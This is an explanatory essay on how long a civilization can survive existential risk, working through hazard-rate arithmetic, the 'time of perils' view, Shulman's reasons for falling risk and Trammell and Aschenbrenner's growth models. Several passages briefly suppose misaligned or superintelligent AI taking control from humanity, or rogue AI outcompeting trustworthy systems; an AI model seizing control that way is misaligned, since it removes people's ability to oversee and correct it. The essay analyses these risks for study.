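# How long a civilization can survive while its technology could destroy it

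## How the level and length of risk determine the chance of survival

Since 1945 humanity has had technology that could kill a large part of it. Nuclear weapons came first, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence may be next, and nobody knows what will follow. A small field of philosophers, economists and risk analysts studies how long a civilization can survive this danger, and whether the danger is temporary or lasts as long as the civilization has powerful technology.

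The best-known hopeful view is the astronomer Carl Sagan's idea that humanity is in a "time of perils", a limited period of high risk followed by lasting safety for those who survive it. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote about its implications for ethics, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord built his book *The Precipice* (2020) around it. Other writers see no good reason to expect lasting safety, and some expect the danger to grow. These writers disagree mainly about how the level of risk will change over time, and the chance of survival can be calculated from that level with fairly simple arithmetic.

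### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could become. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Toby Ord gave two examples that stop short of extinction: a collapse that ruins the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever, and a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, adds a superintelligent AI that takes control from humanity but conserves the species, as people conserve giant pandas.

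Most disasters, even enormous ones, fall outside this definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* separates "endurable" risks, which people can recover from or cope with, from "terminal" ones. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people could still be endurable, as could the collapse of a society if later generations rebuilt. Extinction in particular is hard to cause. As the 2025 review *Extinction of the human species* points out, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

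Mixing up the two kinds of event produces large errors. Suppose, as an illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year and that one such war in a hundred ends in permanent loss. War is then more likely than not within 70 years, but the existential risk from it is only about 1 percent a century.

The risk researchers Cremer and Kemp object to any definition based on lost value, because it ties the field to one group's ideas of what is valuable. Their objection is fair for stable dystopias, where people could disagree about whether the catastrophe had happened, and it helps to check whether an estimate covers only extinction. The arithmetic below does not depend on which definition is used, because it requires only an event that can happen once and cannot be reversed.

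### From hazard to survival

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative risk, H. The chance S of getting through the period is

S = exp(−H)

that is, the number e (about 2.718) to the power of minus H. Surviving a long period means surviving every short piece of it in turn, so the chances of survival multiply, and multiplying those chances amounts to adding the hazards.

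Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic analysis of rules for slowing AI, gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which adds up to a cumulative risk of 0.12 over a year. The chance of catastrophe within the year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Cumulative risk and probability are close when risks are small but diverge when they are large. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative risk of 1.386, which cannot be a probability because it is above 1. The percentages "a century" used below are probabilities. A 20 percent chance in a century corresponds to a hazard rate of 0.223 per century, since exp(−0.223) is 0.8.

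If a civilization faces a constant 20 percent risk of destruction each century, its chance of lasting n centuries is 0.8 to the power n. Half of such civilizations are gone after about 3.1 centuries, and about 11 percent last ten. At one in six per century, which is Ord's estimate for the next hundred years, the half-life is 3.8 centuries. At 0.1 percent, it is about 693 centuries, or some 69,000 years. When the risk is constant, having survived so far doesn't change a civilization's future odds, so those that reach their tenth century at 20 percent still have a half-life of 3.1 centuries from then on.

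Any constant hazard, however small, drives the chance of survival toward zero over time. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking made this point to Ord using a hazard of 1 percent a year, and Ord agreed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) conclude in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if the hazard depends on which technologies exist, a society that freezes its technology keeps the hazard constant and so cannot survive indefinitely.

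When the level of risk is uncertain, the chance of survival should be calculated for each possible level and then averaged. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.1 percent a century. The chance of lasting ten centuries is 11 percent at the higher risk and 99 percent at the lower, which averages to 55 percent. Averaging the risks first, an easy mistake, gives a risk of roughly 10 percent a century and a survival chance of only 35 percent. Over a hundred centuries, the correct method gives about 45 percent, while the mistaken one gives a few in a hundred thousand. Most of the chance of a long future therefore comes from the possibility that the risk is low, even for someone who thinks it is probably high.

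### The natural background

Natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes are the one case where a long record constrains the extinction rate. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) examined which rates are compatible with humanity's survival so far, rather than adding up the known natural dangers, because a list might leave some out. If the yearly rate is μ, the chance of lasting t years is exp(−μt). The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, and at a rate of one in 870,000 a year, its chance of lasting that long would have been only one in ten. At higher rates, the chance would have been even lower. The natural extinction rate is therefore likely to be below one in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.01 percent a century.

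When applied only to the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, the same test gives a bound of one in 87,000. A much stricter test rejects a rate only if that rate makes the record about a million times less likely than a negligible rate would. This test gives a bound of one in 14,000.

This method may underestimate the risk, because only survivors can study the record, and a long run of luck would look the same to them as a safe environment. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this observer selection effect by assuming that early humans had to pass some further step, such as language or science, before anyone could study the record. They found that the effect was modest. If extinction rates were very high, the rare lineages that reached science would mostly be those that did so unusually fast, and they would have a short history behind them. In the simplest model, the bounds move by less than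 a factor of two, however slowly the step tends to arrive. The correction becomes severe only if science requires a nearly fixed wait of close to 200,000 years, which they consider implausible because chance plays such a large part in biological and cultural change.

The result covers only dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over that time. Humanity has no comparably long record of surviving nuclear and engineered biological weapons, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say no similar guarantee exists for them. If today's total risk is anywhere near 20 percent a century, human activity accounts for nearly all of it.

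### How fast the risk has to fall

A civilization can survive forever only if its risk of catastrophe falls over time. Suppose the risk is 20 percent in the first century, 10 percent in the second, 5 percent in the third, and keeps halving. The chance of surviving every century is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which converges to about 0.65. The chance of surviving the first three centuries is 68 percent, so all later centuries together lower it by only about three percentage points.

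According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, long-run survival is possible only if cumulative risk over the entire future is finite. The halving path meets this condition because its cumulative risk never exceeds 0.43, but a constant path does not, because its cumulative risk grows without limit.

Even a risk that keeps falling towards zero can leave no chance of surviving for ever. Suppose the risk in each century is 20 percent divided by the century's number, which gives 20 percent, then 10, then 6.7, then 5. The first two values match the halving path, but the risk then falls more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed. Each time the civilization's age doubles, the risk per century halves but the period of exposure doubles. Every doubling therefore adds about the same amount to the accumulated risk and destroys about 13 percent of the civilizations still standing.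 About 54 percent survive ten centuries, 22 percent a thousand centuries and 5 percent a million centuries, and the share continues to fall towards zero. Among risks that fall as a power of time, 1/t is the boundary, and only those that fall faster leave a chance of surviving for ever. If the risk is 20 percent divided by the square of the century's number, for example, the accumulated risk is finite and about 70 percent of civilizations survive for ever.

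If the risks across all centuries add up to a finite total, that guarantees only that the chance of surviving for ever is above zero. If the initial 20 percent risk falls by a tenth each century, instead of halving as it did in the earlier example, the chance is 12 percent. A delay in reducing the risk also lowers the chance. A civilization that spends five centuries at 20 percent before the risk starts halving has a 27 percent chance, compared with 65 percent if it spends only one century at that level.

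Surviving "for ever" is an idealisation, since physics will presumably make survival impossible at some point. Over a long but limited future, a tiny, constant risk gives almost the same chance of survival as a risk that keeps falling. For example, a risk of one in a billion per century lowers the chance of surviving a million centuries by about a tenth of a percentage point. Ord calls the condition to aim for "existential security", in which existential risk is low and stays low.

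### Risk from waiting and risk from moving

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* divides the hazard, treated so far as a single number, into state risk and transition risk, which delay affects differently. State risk builds up with each year spent in a dangerous condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses the example of asteroids. Without a way to deflect them, a collision is more likely by 2030 than by 2029. Possessing nuclear arsenals is a man-made example. Transition risk comes from making a technological step, however long the step takes. The standard example is creating AI more capable than its makers.

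Total state risk is roughly the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years it lasts. If arsenals carried a risk of 0.1 percent a year (again only an illustration), the chance of disaster would be about 5 percent over fifty years and about 10 percent over a hundred. Transition risk is the chance that a particular step ends in disaster. If that chance is 5 percent, it stays the same whether the step takes five years or fifty, unless people use the extra time to make it safer.

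In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares the choice of whether to build superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have surgery. Without surgery, the patient faces a small daily risk of death that accumulates. Surgery carries a much larger immediate risk but, if it succeeds, gives the patient many more years. Bostrom uses the comparison to argue that, from the standpoint of people alive today, even a high risk from AI is often worth taking. Someone who doubts the competence of AI developers can accept the comparison and still oppose building superintelligence.

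If the danger is state risk, permanently halting technological development is fatal in the long run, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's frozen society illustrates. But if the danger is transition risk, a halt can save a civilization, because it avoids the risk of any further steps. For this case, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, in which each new technology is one more pull of the trigger. Faster development makes the pulls come sooner but doesn't change their number.

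Many real technologies carry both kinds of risk. In Gan's account of AI, a model already in use adds some hazard every month, and training a stronger one adds hazard for each gain in capability.

### Four paths the risk could take

The table gives a simple numerical version of each of the four main views about how risk will change. The numbers are chosen for clarity and are not forecasts.

| Path | Chance of catastrophe | Survive 3 centuries | Survive 10 | Survive 100 |
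|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | 0.1 percent every century | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |
| High and constant | 20 percent every century | 51% | 11% | 2 in 10 billion |
| Rising | 5 percent at first, 5 points more each century | 73% | 3% | 0 |
| High then low | 20 percent at first, halving each century | 68% | 65% | 65% |

A civilization is slightly more likely to survive the first three centuries if its risk is rising than if it is on the path that leads to safety. But after ten centuries of rising risk, its chance of having survived is close to zero. Survival over a few generations is therefore poor evidence about which path a civilization is on.

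People who think the alarming estimates are mistaken hold that risk is always low. Bostrom once took a weaker position. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on his book, he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low relative to the transition risk from AI. By 2026 he was writing that the background risk "looks set to increase".

The path on which risk stays high and constant comes more from an argument than from a forecast. Harris's *Summary* (2023) presents the work of the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that people who believe today's risk is high have good grounds for expecting it to fall.

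Bostrom (2019) worries about the rising path of risk in *The vulnerable world hypothesis*. On this hypothesis, technology that keeps advancing will eventually make the devastation of civilization almost certain, unless the world first acquires much stronger powers of policing and global governance.

Sagan, Parfit and Ord are the best-known proponents of the "time of perils" view, which holds that risk is high for a period and then falls. Ord told Fitch that he believes the present is the most dangerous period humanity will ever face. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why risk might fall, but concede that proponents of the view have mostly asserted it without a strong defence.

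## The case that the danger is temporary

EA Forum's *Time of perils* defines the time of perils hypothesis as the view that people now live in a period of unusually high existential risk. Sagan, Parfit and Ord also think the danger can pass. They base this on a diagnosis of what has gone wrong and on guesses about what better institutions and future technology could fix.

### Power without wisdom

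In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) imagined a sequence of events that might happen on many planets. Intelligent life evolves, discovers that nature follows laws, and soon makes inventions that can save or kill on an enormous scale. Some civilizations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while others perish.

Sagan listed dates to show that Earth has reached this point. Chemists invented CFCs, a family of industrial gases, in the 1920s and 1930s, but nobody discovered that they attack the ozone layer until 1974. Nuclear weapons arrived in 1945, but scientists didn't understand the global effects of a thermonuclear war until 1983. Sagan inferred that other man-made dangers probably remain undiscovered, and that some may be worse. The same delays would make it hard to tell when a time of perils had ended, because a civilization could look safe for decades before anyone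 noticed a danger it had already created.

Sagan accepted that many of these dangers come from science and technology, but he thought the deeper cause was that "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise", a line that Ord (2020) quotes in *The Precipice* to support his own argument. Wisdom here means mainly foresight and restraint. Sagan wanted changes in government, industry, ethics, economics and religion within decades or even years, and admitted that this might be too difficult. He still had hope because people have often made lasting social changes that nearly everyone had thought impossible.

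On one view, civilization can leave the dangerous period safely only by going forward, because giving up technology would bring dangers of its own. Sagan considered two ways of giving it up and rejected both. A simple farming society with strict controls on new knowledge would need a powerful elite to enforce them, which invites abuse and then rebellion. Sooner or later, somebody would also seize the advantages that technology offers. Hunting and gathering would feed a few tens of millions of people at most, and Sagan saw no way to reduce the population to that number without the kind of catastrophe people were trying to avoid. Hunter-gatherers would also be helpless against an asteroid. Ord agrees that without technology the accumulated risk of natural disasters would eventually doom humanity.

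Sagan used "now" to mean the few centuries centred on the year in which someone reads his book. He argued that this period is special because humans have just gained the means both to destroy themselves and to settle other worlds. He was responding to the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III, who reasoned that people most likely live somewhere in the broad middle of their species' history. Gott used only humanity's age to conclude, with 97.5 percent confidence, that it has at most 8 million years left. Sagan concluded that the short-term prospects are worse than Gott's method implies, but that the long-term prospects are better if humanity survives the short term. His argument replaces a single hazard rate with two, a high one now and a low one later.

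Parfit had made a related claim a decade before Sagan. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he called the ethics of future generations the most important part of moral theory, because the next few centuries "will be the most important in human history" (quoted in EA Forum's *Hinge of history*). He wrote explicitly about danger in *On what matters* (2011), saying that humanity would come through its "most dangerous and decisive period" if people acted wisely over the next few hundred years. In a later volume (2017), he added that descendants who survived those centuries could end the risks by spreading through the galaxy.

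MacAskill (2020) argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that the present is not the hinge of history, Parfit's phrase for a uniquely important time. Someone could agree with MacAskill and still think that the present is unusually dangerous and that the danger will pass.

### Why Ord expects the period to be short

Ord dates the start of the dangerous period, which he calls "the Precipice", to the first atomic test in 1945. His best guess is that humanity faced about a one in a hundred risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse during the twentieth century. He puts existential risk for this century at about one in six, and expects it to rise with each later century if humanity's power keeps growing faster than its wisdom.

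At a constant risk of one in six per century, a civilization has a 58 percent chance of lasting three centuries and a 16 percent chance of lasting ten. A rising risk would lower both chances. Ord therefore thinks the period is "unlikely to last more than a small number of centuries" before humanity either reduces the risk to a sustainable level or destroys itself.

If the risk is as high as Ord estimates, the argument gives good reason to expect the period to be short, but no reason to expect it to end safely, since destruction would end it too. If the risk were 1 percent a century, a civilization would have an even chance of staying in danger for almost 7,000 years without a catastrophe. Ord's reasons for optimism are separate and much less rigorous. He argues that people can address these risks because people cause them, and he thinks they will.

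### What existential security requires

The EA Forum post *What is existential security* quotes Ord's book to explain his three-phase plan for humanity. Humanity would first reach existential security, then work out what kind of future would be best during a period he calls the Long Reflection, and only then set about achieving its potential. It makes sense to put security first because a safe civilization has time to think about ethics and correct its mistakes, while an existential catastrophe would be permanent.

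Ord divides the work of reaching existential security into two parts. "Preserving" humanity's potential means getting out of immediate danger by working on the most pressing risks, and "protecting" it means building lasting safeguards so that such dangers never again pose a serious threat. Protection would take major changes in norms and institutions, but people would not have to foresee every future risk. It would be enough to take each new risk seriously from the start, which, judging by Sagan's dates, people have not usually done.

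Some risk will always remain, so Ord proposes a "risk budget" for the whole of the future, which each generation should use sparingly. If humanity cut existential risk to 1 percent a century and held it there, it would last another hundred centuries on average, only about 5 percent of the time it has already survived. If it cut the risk to 1 percent and then reduced it by a tenth every century, it would have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If the same decline began from Ord's estimate of one in six, that chance would be about 17 percent.

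Ord thinks an endless series of risk reductions could be easier than it sounds. A good institution for managing risk, or a better understanding of the risks, keeps working in later centuries, so the risk could keep falling even if effort stayed constant. The number of dangerous inventions may also be limited, and a civilization that had found them all would face no new ones. The first reason is plausible if the institutions last, but the second is a guess, since nobody knows how many dangerous inventions remain.

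### Shulman's seven reasons

A comment on the EA Forum gives a more concrete account of how the risk could fall. *The discount rate is not zero*, posted there in September 2022, argued that existing threats linger, that people keep creating new ones, and that dangerous technology keeps getting easier to obtain. It put humanity's expected future at about 8,200 years. In *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, the researcher Carl Shulman (2022) replied that the catastrophe rate quite likely "approaches zero within a few centuries if civilization survives", and gave seven reasons, each a line or two long. The first column below summarizes them, and the other two explain what each would involve.

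| What Shulman expects | Danger it would remove | What people would have to build |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth and technology that give immunity to natural disasters | Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards | Asteroid tracking and deflection; food and energy supplies that can survive years without normal harvests |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization everywhere | Natural and engineered pandemics | Sensors that can spot unfamiliar pathogens; clean air and protective equipment in ordinary buildings worldwide |
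| Neutral countries immune to nuclear winter | Global famine after smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight | Large-scale food production that needs little sun |
| Cheap local production | A collapse that survivors cannot reverse | Small, versatile factories, with copies of the designs kept in many places |
| Space colonization | Disasters that strike only one place | Settlements that can survive without Earth |
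| Aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI | Loss of control to AI | AI that reliably does what its makers intend and has far more resources than any rogue system |
| Stable policies that advanced technology enforces | War with weapons of mass destruction | AI systems that rival states trust to police their treaties |

These developments would help in different ways. Immunity to natural disasters would hardly change the risk this century, because natural hazards are already such a small part of it, but it would matter over hundreds of thousands of years. Protection from nuclear winter would let countries outside a nuclear war survive and rebuild, though it would not prevent the war. The defences against disease would work even against an unidentified attacker, but once invented, they would still have to be deployed almost everywhere.

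The total risk can approach zero only if people eliminate every serious danger. If even one remained, at 1 percent a century, civilization would still last only a hundred centuries on average. Undiscovered dangers are especially difficult because most of Shulman's items address known threats. The two that could most plausibly deal with an unknown threat both rely on advanced AI, which Ord counts among the greatest threats.

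In the forum comments on *The discount rate is not zero*, one commenter doubted that aligned AI could fend off misaligned AI more than 99.9 percent of the time, and thought this danger alone might keep extinction risk at 1 to 5 percent a century. Shulman replied that a rogue AI is most dangerous while there are huge unused resources for it to expand into. The solar system could support trillions of AI systems for every person alive, and once trustworthy systems had taken up that room, a new rogue AI would be vastly outnumbered and have no special advantage. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about a single rogue AI, but it assumes that the systems already in place are trustworthy.

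Shulman's last reason contains a more general argument, that the world will keep changing until it happens on a stable situation and then stay there. But that situation need not be good. A permanent tyranny would also be stable, and it would count as an existential catastrophe.

Shulman thought humanity more than 50 percent likely to reach a robust state of safety. Asked what risk would remain then, he suggested about one in a million per century, leaving aside exotic possibilities such as someone shutting down a simulation in which humans live. At that rate a civilization lasts 100 million years on average, so even odds of reaching safety give an expected future of about 50 million years. If the odds were only 1 percent, the expected future would still be about a million years. To get down to 8,200 years, someone would have to be about 99.99 percent sure that humanity will never reach such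 a state. Shulman is right about the expected length, but a civilization can have a very long expected future and still face a large chance of dying out soon, since even odds of reaching safety mean that half of all civilizations fail.

### The view in 2026

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied Sagan's idea to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. It begins with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilization how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Amodei believes humanity is entering a "rite of passage" of this kind, which he considers inevitable. It would come with AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at once. He wrote that such AI could be one or two years away, or much further off.

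Amodei worries about AI systems with dangerous goals of their own, about people using AI to cause mass destruction or to seize power, and about economic and social upheaval. He rejects the claim that disaster is inevitable and says the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

Some of these dangers may pass once people have learned to build powerful AI safely. The danger of misuse looks more lasting. Amodei notes that the few people with the skill to release a plague have usually had careers and a lot to lose, and that AI could give that ability to people who want to kill. If killing millions became easy, he fears, "sooner or later one of them will do it". That is a state risk, and it would last as long as such people have access to the technology and defences remain weak. He also warns that AI systems across the industry share training methods, which could fail in all of them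 at once. This is a problem for Shulman's picture of many trustworthy systems watching a few bad ones.

Ord also compares humanity to an adolescent. If the million years that a typical mammal species lasts were scaled to an eighty-year human life, humanity would be sixteen. The comparison proves little, because teenagers mature largely on their own and nothing guarantees that a civilization will.

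By July 2026 Ord was arguing for a moratorium on superintelligence, so he evidently did not regard this step as inevitable. His median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038, with an 80 percent range from about three years away to more than a hundred. He offered human cloning as some evidence that restraint is possible, since scientists could have pursued it but most do not want to. Restraint is easier with cloning, though, because cloning promises far less money and military power than AI.

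### How short, and how safe afterwards

Sagan, Parfit, Ord and Shulman all think in terms of a few centuries, but they arrive at the figure differently. Sagan builds it into his definition of "now", Ord derives it from his estimate of the risk, and Shulman's figure is a judgement about how quickly technology will develop. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than four separate calculations would be.

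The hopeful position depends on the claims that the dangerous period is short and that the risk afterward is very low. Suppose the risk during the period is one in six per century. Then 58 percent of civilizations survive if the period lasts three centuries and 16 percent if it lasts ten, so underestimating its length can mean overstating the chance of survival more than threefold. Underestimating the later risk can lead to a far larger error. Of the civilizations that get through the dangerous period, 99.9 percent survive another 100,000 years if the later risk is one in a million per century, but only about one in 23,000 does if it is 1 percent per century.

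## The case that growing wealth and technology bring the risk down

Shulman's forecast of near-zero risk depends on guesses about particular inventions. Economists have tried to reach a similar result from the more general assumptions that technology keeps advancing and makes people richer, and that richer people will pay more to stay alive. Aschenbrenner concluded in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is growth that leads to safety". He had circulated a first draft of the argument in 2019 and later rebuilt it with the economist Philip Trammell.

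### Moving through danger faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with a world that has no safety policy. They assume that the hazard rate, δ(A), depends only on the level of technology, A. It may rise or fall as technology advances, because new technology can be dangerous, like engineered pathogens, or protective, like vaccines. They also assume that the hazard rate never reaches zero and that technology never stops advancing.

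A civilization in this world passes through every level of technology once. At each level it takes on a risk equal to the hazard rate there multiplied by the time it spends there. Adding up these amounts level by level gives the same cumulative risk, H, as adding up the hazard year by year:

H = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Here Ȧ is the speed of progress in levels per year, so 1/Ȧ is the number of years spent at each level. A civilization that spends 50 years at levels where the hazard rate is 0.2 percent a year takes on a cumulative risk of 0.1. If it moves through them twice as fast, it takes on 0.05. Speed affects only the time spent at each level, so faster progress lowers the cumulative risk even while the hazard rate is rising.

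People living through the acceleration could easily think it had made things worse, because they would reach the dangerous technologies sooner. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this gives a reason to slow technology down to someone who cares mostly about the next few decades, but not to someone who cares only about whether civilization ever ends.

Stagnation is the worst choice in this model because it keeps the hazard rate constant forever. Going backwards doesn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

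If the hazard rate doesn't fall fast enough for civilization to survive in the long run, a permanent acceleration in technological progress can make survival possible, but a temporary one can't. Suppose the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the level of technology, A. If A grows by the same amount every year, the hazard rate falls like 1/t, which is just too slow. If A grows by the same percentage every year, the hazard rate falls exponentially and civilization has a chance of lasting.

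None of this is a reason to think that more advanced technology will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that if this model were the only justification, anyone who sped up progress to reduce risk would be acting on "blind hope".

### Why a richer society would buy more safety

Their second model starts from a gloomier assumption, that new technology always makes the world more dangerous unless people do something about it. A planner can now give up some consumption in exchange for safety, by banning risky processes, for example, or by paying for pandemic detection. Let x be the share of possible consumption that society keeps. At x = 1 it gives up nothing, and at x = 0.9 it gives up a tenth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure technology by the consumption it makes possible, so actual consumption is A times x. The hazard rate is

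δ = constant × A^α × x^β

The exponent α is the percentage by which the hazard rate rises when technology advances by 1 percent and x stays the same. The exponent β is the percentage by which the hazard rate falls when society cuts x by 1 percent. In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard rate, while halving x divides it by four. If a society doubles its technology but keeps its consumption the same, x halves and the hazard rate falls by half.

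That is why survival requires β to be larger than α. If β were smaller, a society could devote all the gains from progress to safety and still be in more danger than before. It could reduce the risk only by consuming less and less, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard consumption that shrinks to nothing as another form of civilizational destruction.

Whether people would buy the safety depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. Economists measure this with a number, γ. At γ = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of one more dollar. At γ = 1.5, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner take as a central estimate from macroeconomics, doubling consumption cuts that value to about 35 percent of what it was.

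In a poor society an extra dollar matters a lot and there is less to lose, so the planner adopts each new technology without paying for safety, and the hazard rate rises. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. In the simulation, a year of life is worth about four years of average consumption today, and doubling everyone's wealth would raise that to about six and a half. Eventually safety becomes worth paying for, and the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for it, so the hazard rate falls.

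This rise and fall is called the existential risk Kuznets curve. The name comes from the environmental Kuznets curve, a hypothesis that pollution first increases as a country gets richer and then decreases as its people become willing to pay for clean air and water.

The hazard rate also has to fall fast enough for cumulative risk to be finite, which requires γ to be above 1. An ideal planner balances the benefit of consuming 1 percent more against the harm from the extra risk, which is the hazard rate multiplied by the value of civilization's future. When γ is above 1, the benefit shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of the future levels off. To keep the balance, the planner has to bring the hazard rate down towards zero too, and it falls exponentially, which is fast enough.

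At γ = 1 the hazard rate falls only like 1/t, and below 1 it settles at a constant level, because people always find more consumption worth some risk. Catastrophe is certain in both cases. When γ is below 1, faster growth can even shorten a civilization's expected life, because it ends a fairly safe primitive stage sooner.

The planner does not have to care much about the distant future. In the simulation, welfare a hundred years from now counts only about 14 percent as much as welfare today. The prospect of faster growth also makes the planner more careful now, since there is a better future to lose.

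### What the simulation implies

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their simulation in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and let technology grow by 2 percent a year. They set today's hazard rate at about 0.1 percent a year, a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007, or about 10 percent a century. In the simulation, civilization has about a 65 percent chance, counting from today, of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe.

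The model's hazard rate peaks about 25 years from now, but this is not a forecast, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the numbers partly to make the curve easy to see. They also concede that it is unappealing for the planner to spend nothing on safety until the peak. A small change to the formula would fix this without altering the long-run decline.

That decline is very slow. With their numbers, the hazard rate eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. It would take six or seven centuries after the peak to fall to 1 percent a century. More than nine-tenths of the cumulative risk still ahead comes after the peak, so a society would still face most of the danger when its risk began to fall. This time of perils is much longer than the few centuries that Sagan, Ord and Shulman have in mind.

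It would also be expensive. Three hundred years after the peak, society would be giving up about 97 percent of what it could consume. People would still be about ten times as rich as at the peak because of advances in technology, but no society has accepted a sacrifice on that scale.

A commenter on Aschenbrenner's forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked why his graphs covered hundreds of years when discussions of AI risk usually cover 20 to 100. If the worst danger from AI comes within decades, a decline in risk that takes centuries will come too late to help. But the rate of decline is proportional to the rate of growth, so if AI made technology advance ten times as fast, the long-run decline would also be ten times as fast.

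Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the simulation to test a sudden ten-year leap forward in technology. The leap lowers cumulative risk by about 0.011, exactly as much as removing all risk from the ten years that civilization skips, and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. If the leap itself carried a chance of catastrophe of just over 1 percent, it would do more harm than good.

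Growth can also continue forever and still be too slow. If technology grew as a power of time rather than by a fixed percentage a year, then with the simulation's numbers the exponent would have to be greater than 5 for civilization to have any chance of lasting.

### When progress itself is the danger

So far all the risk has been state risk, which makes the result less surprising: anyone who is in danger for as long as they stay somewhere should leave quickly. Jones's "Russian roulette" model, which dates from 2016, has only transition risk. To cover both kinds, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard rate by the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta):

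δ = constant × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β

Leaving policy aside, doubling the speed of technological progress halves the time spent at each level of technology and multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ. Whether this helps the civilization depends on which effect is larger.

| ζ | Hazard rate at double speed | Total risk over the same advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Half |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 0.7 times as high |
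| 1 | Twice as high | Unchanged |
| 2 | Four times as high | Twice as high |

Jones's model is the case where ζ is 1. Gan makes the same assumption about the danger of training stronger AI. A value above 1 would fit a world where rushing experiments makes them more dangerous, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next.

The preferences that make growth safe in the state-risk model bring it to an end in Jones's model. If γ is above 1, his planner eventually stops technological development altogether, because people are already rich and a little more consumption is not worth another risk of catastrophe.

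Good policy makes faster progress less harmful, because an ideal planner spends more on safety when faster progress raises the hazard rate. Once society is spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With the simulation's values for β and γ, that threshold is 5 instead of 1.

I would not lean on that number, and neither do its inventors.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this part of their work "in no sense a thorough study", because in the formula, a single safety measure covers all experiments under way. That is realistic for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for protective equipment, since each laboratory has to buy its own.

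### A safest speed

In December 2025 Trammell and Aschenbrenner published a new version with a different main claim. In the 2024 abstract, they concluded that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly or if acceleration is itself a direct source of danger. In the new abstract, they say the growth rate that minimizes cumulative risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Faster progress makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it they have to trade one for the other.

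A passage from the new version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), explains why there can be a safest speed. If the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, going faster increases transition risk but reduces state risk. The safest speed may then be finite, but it is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

The safest speed of progress depends on the sizes of the two risks, as a made-up example shows. Suppose state risk is 0.1 percent a year at any speed, and transition risk is 0.025 percent a year at today's speed and rises with the square of the speed. The total risk from making the progress that now takes one year is then 0.125 percent at today's speed. It falls to its minimum of 0.1 percent at double speed and is back to 0.125 percent at four times today's speed. But if transition risk at today's speed were 0.4 percent a year, the safest speed would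 be half of today's.

Both cases fit the new claim. The claim is a strong argument against stopping technology permanently, but it cannot settle whether AI is now advancing too quickly. That depends on the sizes of the two risks, and the case for a temporary pause also depends on what people do with the time.

### Safety that cannot be hurried

The case for speed also assumes that whatever makes the world safer accelerates along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample themselves. Suppose danger grows with technology, while safety policies and tools improve on a fixed calendar:

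δ = A × (1 + t)^−2

If technology grows like (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard rate falls like (1 + t)^−1.5. Cumulative risk is then 2, which gives civilization a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If technology instead grows like (1 + t)^1.5 and everything else stays the same, the hazard rate falls more slowly, like (1 + t)^−0.5. Cumulative risk is then infinite, and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

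Faster progress probably speeds up some safeguards but not others. Better sensors and vaccines come from the same progress that creates new dangers, but treaties and trust between governments may take years however fast technology advances. Sagan listed delays between inventions and the discovery of their dangers. If such delays stay the same length, faster progress means people will be using more inventions whose dangers nobody has noticed yet.

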